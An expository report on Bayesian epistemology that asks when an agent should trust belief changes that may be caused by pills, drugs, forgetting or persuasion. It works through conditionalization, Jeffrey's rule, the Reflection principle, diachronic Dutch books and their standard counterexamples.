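# Whether an agent can trust a belief-forming process that may be altered

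## The question and the ideas it rests on

A reasoner's beliefs change all the time, and usually she expects the new ones to be better than the old. A doctor who orders a scan expects to know more about her patient tomorrow, and if she could learn tomorrow's opinion today, she would adopt it. But a drug, a fever, forgetting or (in a computer) a rewritten program can also change a reasoner's beliefs, and these bypass her reasoning. In this report, an alteration is any change of that kind. A theory of rational belief ought to explain when someone who knows that alterations happen should trust the process that forms her beliefs. This is hard, partly because an altered belief may feel just like any other.

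Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of rational agents, illustrates the problem with a pill. Someone who trusts her own thinking would be inclined to accept a claim now if she learned that another week of careful thought would convince her of it. But if she is about to swallow a pill that will rewrite her beliefs and leave her certain that the moon is hollow, that future certainty gives her no reason to believe it today. She can consistently trust the week of thought and distrust the pill.

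She also isn't just protecting her current beliefs. Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* points out that a person can prefer someone else's opinions to her own without knowing what they are, because she thinks the other person knows more. The essay treats values the same way. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people, since he does not now want anyone murdered. Demski grants that agents tend to guard against arbitrary changes like this one, but says no law of rationality forbids them to welcome other changes to their values. So an agent who followed a rule of keeping everything as it is would be right to refuse the pill but wrong to refuse the week of thought.

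The case raises three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Should she trust the beliefs she will have after a possible alteration?
2. Should she trust the reasoning she is using now, given that something may already have altered it?
3. Which physical facts, about her brain or about a computer, would settle either of these?

Before she takes the pill, she can work out its effects with a mind she has no special reason to doubt, and decide in advance to discount them. Once she suspects that she took it last night, she loses that advantage, because any argument that her thinking is sound relies on that same thinking. She can't stop thinking either. In *Evidence*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a person's evidence must sometimes leave her unsure whether she is rational, yet must always warrant treating that evidence as a guide. He also reports that these two requirements are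 surprisingly hard to reconcile.

Even a perfect scan of her brain would not settle the question about physical facts. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and so can a step of the program the computer is running. Both flips are electrical events, and they leave the bit in the same state. To count the program's flip as reasoning and the cosmic ray's as damage, she needs a bridge principle, a rule that connects physical descriptions with descriptions of good thinking, and physics does not supply one.

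### Credences, evidence and bets

Most work on these questions uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require that no credence is negative, that the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1, and that the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

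Suppose a commuter divides tomorrow morning into four possibilities. She assigns a credence of 0.15 to snow with a late train, 0.05 to snow with a punctual train, 0.20 to a late train without snow and 0.60 to a punctual train without snow. Her credence in snow is then 0.20. Her conditional probability for a late train given snow, written P(late|snow), is her credence in both together divided by her credence in snow, which is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. It expresses how likely she finds a late train on the supposition that it snows, and she has it tonight, before she can see whether it has snowed.

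Conditionalization is the rule that turns such suppositions into new beliefs. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. If the commuter wakes to snow, she lowers her credences in the two snowless possibilities to zero and multiplies the other two by a common factor (here 5) so that they add up to 1. She ends with 0.75 for a late train and 0.25 for a punctual one. She is still three times as confident of snow with a late train as of snow with a punctual one, which seems right, because both possibilities include snow and learning of it favors neither.

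People often confuse this rule with Bayes' theorem. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability and relates a person's credences at a single time, but the updating rule relates her credences at two different times, as *Conditionalization*, an entry in the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, stresses. This distinction matters a great deal for the pill, because if a drug replaced all of a person's credences overnight with a different and equally coherent set, she would break no law of probability on either day. Whatever is wrong with the change lies in how her credences on the two days are related, which the laws of probability alone do not govern.

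The best-known argument for obeying these rules appeals to betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which add up to more than 1. She therefore considers $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and collects $100 whether or not A is true, so she loses $5 to a bookmaker who needs to know nothing about A. Critics reply that a person who loathes gambling may have good reasons to decline fair bets, and that losing money is a practical misfortune, which makes it an odd proof that a belief is irrational.

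David Lewis extended the idea to conditionalization, in an argument that Paul Teller reported in 1973. Suppose a person plans to respond to learning E with credences other than her current ones conditional on E. A bookmaker who knows her plan can place some bets with her now and others after she learns whether E is true, so that she loses overall even though each bet looked fair when she took it. *Conditionalization* notes two weaknesses in this argument. The person judges the bets at two times using different credences, so it is unclear why bets that are fair individually should also be fair as a package. The argument also shows at most that she should *plan* to conditionalize, which leaves a gap when her beliefs may be altered, since a pill can stop her from carrying out a good plan.

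### Evidence that falls short of certainty

An agent can conditionalize only on a proposition that she has become certain of. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher whose work set off much of this debate, thought that experience often doesn't provide one. His standard example is a piece of cloth seen in dim light, which might be green, blue or possibly purple. Looking at it changes a person's opinion about its colour without making her certain which colour it is.

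Let B be the proposition that the cloth is green, and let q be the credence in B that she has after the glimpse. Jeffrey's rule for her new credence in any other proposition A is

new P(A) = P(A|B)q + P(A|not-B)(1 − q).

Suppose she is a tailor, and A is the proposition that this is the bolt she ordered for a customer. She thinks A is 0.8 likely if the cloth is green and 0.1 likely if it isn't. Before looking, her credence in green is 0.3, so her credence in A is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.31. The glimpse raises her credence in green to 0.7, so her credence in A becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.59. If she carried the cloth to the window and became certain that it was green, q would be 1 and the formula would give 0.8, the same answer as conditionalization, which is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

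A defender of the older rule can reply that the tailor, though unsure that the cloth is green, may be certain of how it looked to her and can conditionalize on that. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey answers with a case from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with about even chances. When you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud jumps to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound justified the jump, but you could not put them into a sentence, and you would not recognise the immensely long sentence describing them if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey argues that nearly all everyday recognition works like this, from friends' faces to the taste of familiar food, and that nobody is irrational for being unable to produce such a sentence.

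According to Jeffrey, conditioning on E gives the right result exactly when the person now fully believes E and her credences conditional on E have not changed. His own rule drops the first requirement but keeps the second, which is called rigidity. In the tailor's case, rigidity means that the glimpse changed her mind about the colour but not her views on how colour bears on which bolt this is. Jeffrey did not think that rigidity always holds, and he regarded a rule that requires it as unjustified where it fails. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) develops a rule for cases where rigidity fails because a person, in learning that something is true, also changes her views about what makes it true. If the tailor ordered emerald cloth, and she sees that this cloth is green but comes to suspect that it is olive, her 0.8 should change.

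The drawback of this flexibility is that Jeffrey's rule places no limit on the number q. It takes q as given and spreads its effects through the rest of the tailor's beliefs. *Conditionalization* objects that, without a separate account of evidence, the rule looks more like a description of how a coherent person's credences moved than a norm for moving them. The entry connects this with a technical oddity, that the order of the inputs can matter. If one glimpse sets the tailor's credence in green to 0.7 and a later one sets it to 0.6, she ends at 0.6, but if the glimpses come in the opposite order, she ends at 0.7. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 to treat the input as how strongly an experience pushes a credence, so that the order no longer matters. David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg object that an experience would then push equally hard whatever else the person believed. A tailor who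 knows that the shop lamp has a green tint should surely let a greenish look count for less.

### Classical and radical probabilism

The strict classical Bayesian position assumes that an observation makes some proposition certain, that the agent's probabilities conditional on that proposition stay fixed while she learns it, and that only observations can rationally change a belief. Certainty is then permanent, because conditionalizing cannot lower a credence from 1, and the agent has no rational way to forget. Some Bayesians avoid this problem by recalculating the agent's beliefs each time from her original credences and whatever evidence she still has.

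Jeffrey called his alternative radical probabilism. It still requires credences to be coherent at each time, and it drops all three assumptions as general requirements, though any of them may hold on a particular occasion. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey also denied that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point. On this view, probabilistic judgment is basic and does not have to rest on certainties.

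The examples of the dim cloth and the recorded voice count against the assumption that observations are certain. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* argues against the assumption that an agent can learn only from observations. Someone who has not yet factored a large number may spread their credence widely over its possible prime factors. Running a factoring algorithm improves those credences without adding any new fact about the outside world. Demski sees no way to justify ruling out learning by thought alone, except for an agent with unlimited computing power, which would already have done all the thinking.

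In his other example, a Bayesian observer considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. She starts with equal credence in each, but the coin is in fact fair. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. When heads lead by five, the odds are 32 to 1 and she is about 97 per cent confident in the heads-heavy hypothesis, which is false. Because a fair coin's lead wanders back and forth without end, she will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. She would do better to keep her credence evenly split, and better still to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But conditionalization cannot raise the credence of a hypothesis that started with none, so she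 would have to break that rule to add it.

These are good reasons to drop the classical assumptions, but doing so makes the pill much harder to deal with. Suppose the tailor never sees her cloth, but swallows a pill whose only direct effect is to raise her credence that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.7. A classical Bayesian can easily explain that this change was wrong because no evidence supported it. The most the tailor learned is that she took a pill, and her credence in green given that she took a pill was still 0.3, so she should have stayed at 0.3.

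Even this diagnosis works better before she takes the pill than afterward. It compares her new credences with her old ones, and a pill could also rewrite her memory of the old ones so that the comparison reveals no problem. But a radical probabilist cannot use the diagnosis even beforehand, because she already accepts that a rational change in credence may come without any proposition to conditionalize on. The lack of one therefore cannot be what makes the pill's change irrational.

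Requiring an experience instead, such as the tailor's sight of the cloth, would work for the recorded voice but not for the factoring or the coin, where the improvement comes from thinking. A drug can also produce vivid experiences of its own. *Subjective Probability*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Jeffrey's book of that name, describes learning in his theory as an event that alters an agent's credences, not necessarily by conditionalizing on a proposition, and swallowing the pill also fits that description.

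The arithmetic doesn't distinguish the pill from the glimpse either. If the pill leaves the tailor's conditional credences alone, Jeffrey's formula applies to it exactly as it did to the glimpse, and her credence that this is the customer's bolt goes to 0.59 in both cases. A pill that also changed her conditional credences would hardly be easier to detect. Jeffrey observes that his rule fits any change in credences over a finite set of possibilities, as long as the possibilities are divided finely enough and none rises from zero. He adds that a person who used the rule that way would be starting over.

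So the radical probabilist can't distinguish the pill from the glimpse by comparing the credences before and after. Demski looks for the difference in the process that produced the change, and writes of a virtuous epistemic process whose next output an agent is willing to believe. The agent must then rank some ways of forming beliefs above others. Critics have doubted that Jeffrey's followers are entitled to do this, because if all probabilities are subjective, it is unclear how one person's judgment can be better than another's. *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, an essay in memory of Jeffrey, treats this as one of the two main challenges to his view and argues that it can be met. The problem is more pressing for the tailor than in a dispute between two people, because both judgments are hers, one from before the pill and one from after.

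## The betting argument for trusting your future beliefs

The tailor needs a rule that connects her judgments from before and after the pill. The rule philosophers have argued about most, Reflection, has her defer to the later judgment. If P0 stands for a person's credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time, Reflection requires that

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r

for any proposition A and any number r that she thinks her later credence might take. Suppose that tomorrow the tailor will be 0.7 confident that her cloth is green. On that supposition, she should be 0.7 confident of it today. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes a person who obeys the principle as treating her future self as an expert. If she doesn't know what her later credence will be, she averages the candidates, giving more weight to the likelier ones, so that her credence today equals the credence she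 expects to have (the martingale property).

The statistician Michael Goldstein published a principle equivalent to Reflection in 1983. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who did not know of Goldstein's work, defended Reflection in "Belief and the Will" (1984). He agreed with Jeffrey that rational people may change their minds in ways other than conditionalizing. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he explained that he saw Reflection as a weaker requirement that might still bind people who learn in those other ways. Green and Hitchcock, in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), connect Reflection with van Fraassen's view that a person who states a credence is making a commitment, not merely describing her mind.

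### Three bets on rain

*Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2011) introduces the argument with an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each. The next day he changes his mind about the market and sells them at $18, which now seems a fair price to him. He has lost $1,000 without doing anything irrational. But he would be foolish to pay $20 today if he were already certain that tomorrow he would think $18 fair.

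The full argument covers people who are unsure what they will think. Take a woman who has a credence of 0.20 that tomorrow her credence in rain will be 0.50. Supposing that it will be, she now thinks rain only 0.25 likely, where Reflection requires 0.50. A bookmaker can then arrange three bets with her:

1. Today she sells him a ticket for $10. If her credence tomorrow is 0.50, the ticket pays him $40 in the event of rain. If her credence is anything else, she refunds his $10.
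2. Today she also makes a side bet about her own credence. She wins $8 if it is 0.50 tomorrow and loses $2 if it isn't.
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.50, she bets $20 on rain at even money.

Each bet is fair by her credences when she makes it. The ticket is worth a quarter of $40 to her, on the supposition that the sale stands. Odds of four to one are right for something she thinks 0.20 likely, and even money is right for someone who is 0.50 confident of rain. Her winnings and losses come out as follows:

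| | Credence 0.50, rain | Credence 0.50, no rain | Any other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −$30 | +$10 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$8 | +$8 | −$2 |
| Even-money bet | +$20 | −$20 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The ticket is a bet against rain and the even-money bet is a bet on rain at worse odds, so together they cost her $10 whether or not it rains. The side bet pays her $8 if the even-money bet happens, leaving her with a $2 loss, and costs her $2 if it doesn't.

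The argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let n be her present credence in A given that her later credence will be r, and let d be her credence that it will be r. For every dollar at stake, the two opposite bets on A lose her r − n if her later credence is r. The side bet returns (1 − d)(r − n) in that case and costs her d(r − n) otherwise, so she always loses d(r − n). In the example, she loses 0.20 × 0.25 × $40, or $2. If r is smaller than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet. The loss is small when she thinks the later credence unlikely, but it disappears only if r equals n, which is what Reflection requires.

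### The same bets against someone who does not conditionalize

The Lewis–Teller argument for conditionalization uses the same bets, with a piece of evidence in place of the later credence. The commuter from the previous section had a credence of 0.20 in snow, and of 0.75 in a late train given snow. Suppose she plans to be only 0.55 confident of a late train if she wakes to snow. Tonight the bookmaker sells her a $75 ticket that pays $100 if it snows and the train is late, and is refunded if it doesn't snow. She also takes a side bet that wins $16 if it snows and loses $4 if it doesn't. If it snows, he buys the ticket back in the morning for $55, which she then considers fair, so she loses $20 on the ticket and wins $16 on the side bet. If it doesn't snow, she gets her refund and loses the side bet. Either way she loses $4, and the formula d(r − n) gives the same figure when the signs are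 reversed.

The two arguments differ only in what triggers the last bet. The trigger is the snow in the commuter's case and the woman's own new credence, however she came to have it, in the rain example. Because the arguments are otherwise the same, people who reject Reflection over cases such as belief-changing drugs often come to doubt the argument for conditionalization too.

Fuchs and Schack treat conditionalization as a special case of the same idea. If the commuter is certain tonight that she would adopt a particular credence in a late train if it snowed, coherence requires her to have that same credence tonight, conditional on snow. But they stress that this constrains only her beliefs tonight. They imagine a physicist who records 4,000 measurements as zeros and ones, in roughly equal numbers. Under conditionalization, he should bet on the next digit at roughly even odds. He then notices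 that his data match the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and becomes 0.99 confident that the next digit will match too. He had no idea beforehand that he would change his mind this way, so no bookmaker could have planned for it, and on Fuchs and Schack's account he is not incoherent.

They also deny that Reflection determines which of her credences a person should change. The woman in the rain example can restore coherence by raising her current credence from 0.25 to 0.50, or by making sure that her credence tomorrow won't be 0.50.

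### What the bettor and the bookmaker must know

The betting argument for Reflection takes several things for granted:

- The bettor has a definite credence in rain on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be 0.50, and she will still have a definite credence in rain tomorrow.
- She accepts any bet that is fair by her credences at the time, and a dollar tomorrow is worth as much to her as a dollar today.
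- The bookmaker knows her present credences well enough to set his prices.
- Tomorrow the bookmaker will know whether her credence in rain is 0.50.
- Tomorrow she will know this too. Otherwise he would be winning by knowing more than she does, which would not show that she is irrational.

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2023), disputes the assumptions about what the agent and the bookmaker will each know tomorrow. Suppose her credence is 0.50, but the bookmaker thinks it is something else, so he doesn't offer the even-money bet. If the day stays dry, she keeps $10 from the ticket and wins $8 on the side bet. That leaves her $18 richer, so the bets do not guarantee a loss.

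A defender might reply that the bettor knows her own credences, so it is fair for the bookmaker to know them too. But Rescorla thinks that people make mistakes about their own minds, as they do about everything else. His example is a defence attorney who is highly confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he is not confident of it. Rescorla says that an argument about how people should treat their own credences should not assume that they know them perfectly.

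The argument for conditionalization has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the commuter and the bookmaker can't be wrong about whether it has snowed. Rescorla can repair it by having the bookmaker offer to buy back the ticket whatever the two of them come to believe about the snow, with the sale called off if it did not in fact snow. If the commuter wrongly believes that there was no snow, she is certain that the sale is off and has no objection to it. She then loses $4 even when both of them are mistaken. *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2023) derives this repaired argument from a more general one that covers many other ways of updating.

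No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that, in this wider range of cases, a bookmaker can't guarantee a loss for a person who has coherent credences and always conditionalizes, whether or not she obeys Reflection. Suppose the woman in the rain example becomes certain that her credence in rain is now 0.50, and conditionalizes on this. Her credence in rain is then 0.25, so she is wrong about her own credence, but she declines the even-money bet and the bookmaker's plan fails. Rescorla admits that this would be a strange way to learn about the weather. His theorem also covers ordinary evidence, but not changes like Jeffrey's, in which the person doesn't become certain of anything.

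A person's mistakes about her own credences may not protect her for long, because her actions can reveal those credences. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes someone who will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 today, but she expects it to be 0.75 tomorrow (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), so she violates Reflection. If she could see tomorrow that she was undecided, she could work out that the coin had landed tails, so she can stay undecided only if she is unsure what her own credence is.

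Now suppose that each day she posts a price, equal to her credence in heads, at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. A bookmaker who knows how she updates buys a ticket today for 50 cents. If tomorrow's price is $1, he sells it back to her. If the price is still 50 cents, he knows that the coin landed tails, so he sells her that ticket and another like it, both worthless. He makes 50 cents either way. She can also learn how the coin landed from her prices, but if she does, she stops violating Reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that when such an agent is known to act reliably on her credences, her violations are either short-lived or open to exploitation by a bookmaker who can respond to what she does. A bookmaker who must fix all his bets in advance can't exploit her. For her violations to last without being exploitable, her actions must also be an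 unreliable guide to her credences, and it is unclear what coherence amounts to for someone like that. So Rescorla shows that the betting argument doesn't cover everyone who violates Reflection, but the exceptions are more unusual than people who are merely ignorant of their own minds.

### Seeing the loss coming

The bettor can add up the table as easily as the bookmaker can. Isaac Levi (1987) and Patrick Maher (1992) objected that she would see the loss coming and refuse the early bets, even though each looks fair on its own. Brian Skyrms answered them in 1993, and Briggs finds his reply compelling.

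Refusing the ticket and the side bet helps her only if it stops the bookmaker from offering the even-money bet tomorrow. Suppose he will offer it anyway. She thinks there is a 0.20 chance that she will take it, and by her present credences it would then lose her $10 on average, so today she expects it to cost her $2. Refusing the two early bets saves her from a certain loss of $2 but leaves her with a gamble on which she expects to lose $2. If the bookmaker pays her an extra cent to take the early bets, she expects to do better by accepting them, and she then loses $1.99 for certain.

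The woman in the rain example might instead resolve to refuse tomorrow's bet. Van Fraassen considers this reply in the case of a boy who thinks one block is worth three marbles, and who knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He can trade three marbles for a block now and trade nine blocks next year to get them back. The boy can't plan to refuse the second trade, because he is sure that he will think it fair then. The woman is in the same position, because if her credence is 0.50 tomorrow, she will see nothing wrong with betting on rain at even money.

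### A forecaster instead of a bookmaker

By 1995, van Fraassen wanted to defend Reflection without betting arguments. He thought these arguments relied on a model of decision-making that might be too simple, and he didn't want a theory of opinion to take on the problems of a theory of choice. He still valued bets as a way of discovering principles.

He imagines a weather forecaster who follows a written manual, announcing the chance of rain for the next day at 6 p.m. and updating it at 8 a.m. One evening the forecaster announces 50 per cent. Someone studies the manual and finds that, whatever data come in overnight, the morning forecast will be below 20 per cent. The forecaster's procedures are clearly flawed. A listener deciding tonight whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow wants the evening forecast to be the best available estimate of the morning one, and the manual shows that 50 per cent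 is too high.

The defect also shows up in the forecaster's record, even if no bookmaker exploits it. Suppose he says "rain" when his probability is above two thirds and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. On each of 100 days, he says "rain" in the evening and, following the manual, "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rains on fewer than two thirds of those days, his evening forecasts are wrong more than a third of the time. If it rains on more than two thirds, his morning forecasts understate the chance of rain.

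Van Fraassen concludes from the case that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions that, as far as she can now tell, she might have at a given later time. He calls this principle General Reflection. It rules out a present opinion that is higher than all of those later opinions or lower than all of them. It is easier to satisfy than the original formula, and it also applies to people whose opinions are too vague to express as exact numbers. A person can satisfy it even if she expects to become overconfident, since that only widens the range.

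General Reflection becomes much more demanding when it covers expected values as well as probabilities. Suppose the even-money bet on rain is called off if the woman's credence tomorrow isn't 0.50. Tomorrow she will value it at zero whatever her credence is, because the bet will be either off or fair. Today she values it at −$2, which violates General Reflection because zero is the only value she could give it tomorrow. Van Fraassen uses this reasoning to derive the original formula for anyone with exact credences. The derivation assumes that she will know tomorrow what her credence is, so even without a bookmaker it needs the assumption about self-knowledge that Rescorla rejects.

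Richard Pettigrew has also given a betting argument for two versions of General Reflection, and it allows for people who become certain of falsehoods. Rescorla thinks this argument is compatible with his own conclusions, because Pettigrew's principles relate a person's present credences to her possible later ones without constraining her present beliefs about what those later credences will be.

Van Fraassen concedes that his argument depends on a special case, a professional who cares about the quality of his forecasts. The forecaster can also rewrite his manual, which a person who expects her beliefs to change overnight may have no way to do. For everyone else, van Fraassen points out that anyone who always conditionalizes satisfies General Reflection automatically. The commuter's credence in a late train is 0.35 tonight, and in the morning it will be 0.75 if it has snowed and 0.25 if it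 hasn't. Her present credence lies between these two because it is their average, weighted by the chances of snow and no snow. Rescorla reports Jonathan Weisberg's objection that this follows only if she is certain tonight that she will conditionalize tomorrow and will know her own credences when she does. A person who thinks something might alter her beliefs overnight cannot be certain of that.

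## Drugs, forgetting and persuasion: the cases against it

The best-known counterexample to Reflection comes from *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), in which David Christensen describes LSQ, an imaginary drug that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman is certain that she will have taken LSQ by tomorrow, and so will be 0.99 confident that she can fly. Reflection requires her to be that confident today, before the drug has had any effect. This is absurd, because taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly.

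The case doesn't depend on her being to blame for taking the drug. It works just as well if someone slipped it into her drink, or even if there was no drug. If a friend who is usually right tells her that her drink contained LSQ, she has good reason to expect the strange belief, even if the friend is mistaken this time.

The problem arises even if she isn't certain that she drank LSQ. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she did, and is sure that otherwise she will go on thinking that she can't fly. Reflection requires her credence that she can fly to be 0.99 on the supposition that it will later be 0.99. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will be, so her credence today would have to be about 0.495. Christensen concluded, in words that van Fraassen quotes, that satisfying Reflection would sometimes be "downright stupid".

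The bookmaker can still guarantee that she loses money. Suppose she is certain that the drug is coming and has a credence of 0.001 today that she can fly. She will sell him a ticket for 10 cents that pays $100 if she can. Tomorrow, when her credence is 0.99, she will buy it back for $99, so she loses $98.90 whether or not she can fly. She could avoid the loss by becoming 0.99 confident today, but the case was meant to show that she shouldn't. So if a guaranteed loss is always a sign of irrationality, either the verdict about LSQ is wrong or the betting argument is flawed.

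### Forgetting, persuasion and changed standards

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six types. In most of the types other than LSQ's, the person stays sane, so a defender of Reflection could not dismiss those cases as temporary madness, as they might dismiss LSQ.

William Talbott (1991) describes someone eating spaghetti and meatballs. She expects to have forgotten the meal by some later date, when she will remember only that she eats spaghetti one night in ten. Her credence that she ate it on this night will then be 0.10. Reflection requires the same credence now, with the plate in front of her. Unlike the belief that LSQ produces, the later credence is sensible for someone who has forgotten, but it is based on less evidence than she has at dinner. When an opinion changes because evidence is lost, the earlier opinion is the one to trust. Spohn (2023) proposes to complete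 Reflection with a backward-looking principle that covers forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

In a case from Frank Arntzenius (2003), a person can lose confidence in an accurate memory. Monks are taking a traveller to Shangri-La, and they toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains and she keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and when she arrives the monks replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. Suppose she is now on the mountain path. Nobody will alter her memories, but she will have no way of knowing this when she arrives, so her credence that she came through the mountains will drop to 0.5. While she is on the path, her credence that she is going through the mountains should obviously be 1, even if she supposes that it will later be 0.5.

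Patrick Maher (1992) describes a case in which the later belief comes from listening to someone. Persi is a magician, and you are 0.9 confident that he knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that once he has spoken, you will be certain that he knows. If he says "heads", you will become certain of heads. Reflection requires you to be certain of heads now, on the supposition that this will happen. But there is a 0.1 chance that he is guessing, and a guess is wrong half the time, so the right credence is 0.95. Persi is still worth listening to, even though you will trust him slightly too much.

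Luc Bovens (1995) imagines a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Reflection requires her to lower her confidence now, and to lower it more the likelier she thinks she is to end up doubting the hypothesis. This seems premature to many people, because expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it.

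Briggs sides with Reflection here, provided that the scientist expects the new evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her credence in the hypothesis will fall to 0.01. Even if she would otherwise become certain of it, the average of her later credences is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11. Her colleagues' disappointments are already evidence about her own discovery, so she can't reasonably remain highly confident while she waits for the details. Briggs allows that the scientist may have practical reasons for optimism, for instance if a scientific career requires it.

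In Briggs's own case, an agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that a few years there would probably make her a theist. If she supposes that she will come out 0.90 confident that God exists, Reflection requires the same credence now, although her enrolment is hardly evidence for God. The university will change her standards for what counts as a good reason, but it won't damage her memory or her ability to reason.

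The answer depends on how she expects the university to affect her judgment. If she expects it to ruin her judgment, she should ignore the theism she will acquire there. If she thinks that she is bad at noticing evidence for God and that the professors would teach her to notice it, Briggs says she should follow Reflection. If she expects a bit of both, the case resembles Persi's.

### Whether beliefs at different times must agree

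Christensen thinks the betting argument is at fault. It is inconsistent to be certain both that it will rain and that it won't, but someone who believes it on Monday and denies it on Tuesday has just changed her mind. On his view, a person's credences at two times don't have to agree any more than two people's credences do. If one neighbour thinks rain 0.25 likely and another thinks it 0.50 likely, a bookmaker can buy a $100 ticket on rain from the first for $25 and sell it to the second for $50. He makes $25 whether or not it rains, but that doesn't show that either neighbour is irrational.

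This deals with all the cases at once, but it also removes the betting argument for conditionalization. Briggs thinks it goes too far, because a person can't draw inferences or make plans unless her earlier and later selves fit together better than two strangers do. She must be free to change her mind, but not by following a policy that makes no sense to her now.

Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, locates the error elsewhere. He says the betting argument for conditionalization tests a strategy, not just a pair of credences at two times. The commuter has her conditional credence and her conflicting plan at the same time, so the comparison with two neighbours doesn't fit her.

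It fits the woman with the spiked drink better. Her belief that she can fly won't result from any strategy of hers, and she predicts it as she might predict a headache. So Skyrms's point supports the argument for conditionalization but does little to support Reflection in cases like LSQ.

Green and Hitchcock keep Reflection but, as Briggs reports their view, take it to describe only "Rational Joe", a mildly idealized person whose credences usually fit his evidence. Joe sometimes overestimates or underestimates how strongly his evidence supports something, but he corrects these mistakes when he notices them. He expects to remain rational, and he expects his overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. He can therefore trust his later credences on average without thinking that any particular one is right, and this is enough for him to obey Reflection.

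But most people know of faults in their thinking that they can't correct. Briggs compares them to people who copy the angels' policy of never apologising for past mistakes, which makes sense only for angels. None of the counterexamples requires the person to be less rational than Joe. She only has to suspect that something will go wrong with her beliefs, and it would be strange to call her irrational for admitting that she is fallible. Green and Hitchcock's view also leaves it unclear what happens to the betting argument for people unlike Joe, who still lose money.

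### Ulysses and the sirens

Van Fraassen gave his own answer in 1995, with Ulysses as his main example. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the sirens. He believes that steering toward the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that while he hears the song he will believe that doing so would lead to peace and happiness. If he is rational and violates Reflection, the principle is false. Van Fraassen set out to show that there is no case in which an agent is rational and violates Reflection.

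Jeffrey had proposed a simpler solution in 1988, applying Reflection only to changes of mind that the person now regards as reasonable. He was responding to examples by Skyrms, including one in which a villain infests someone with a mind-controlling worm. Van Fraassen regarded Jeffrey's proposal as a revision of the principle and thought a defence was still possible.

Van Fraassen's first case is someone who expects to be dead next year. That person expects to have no opinions then, so Reflection has nothing to apply to. The same is true of someone who expects to be in a coma. He extends the point to people who talk in their sleep, repeat what a torturer dictates or act on a hypnotist's suggestion, because the sentences they produce don't express their own opinions. He would treat the confidence that LSQ produces in the same way if it is beyond the woman's control.

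This won't work for fear, fatigue, infatuation or a few glasses of wine, because people in those states still have opinions. Here van Fraassen appeals to a person's integrity. He imagines a scientist whose team has found that belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical, is caused by a dietary deficiency. She isn't a materialist, but she learns that her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. He denies that she should forecast her conversion as she might forecast that her hair will turn grey.

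Van Fraassen compares her to people whose chilblains hurt before it rains. If their condition gets worse, they learn to predict rain only when the pain is stronger than it used to be. In the same way, the scientist may feel drawn to materialism without treating that feeling as her considered opinion. If the deficiency destroys her ability to make this correction, she is no longer forming opinions, and he treats her like the person under hypnosis.

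Every counterexample therefore faces a dilemma. If the person can control how her opinions change, she is committed, as a matter of integrity, to changing them rationally. If she can't, what she says later is no guide to her opinions. Ordinary carelessness and error don't violate Reflection, because she can't foresee which way they will shift her opinions, and where she can, she should allow for the shift.

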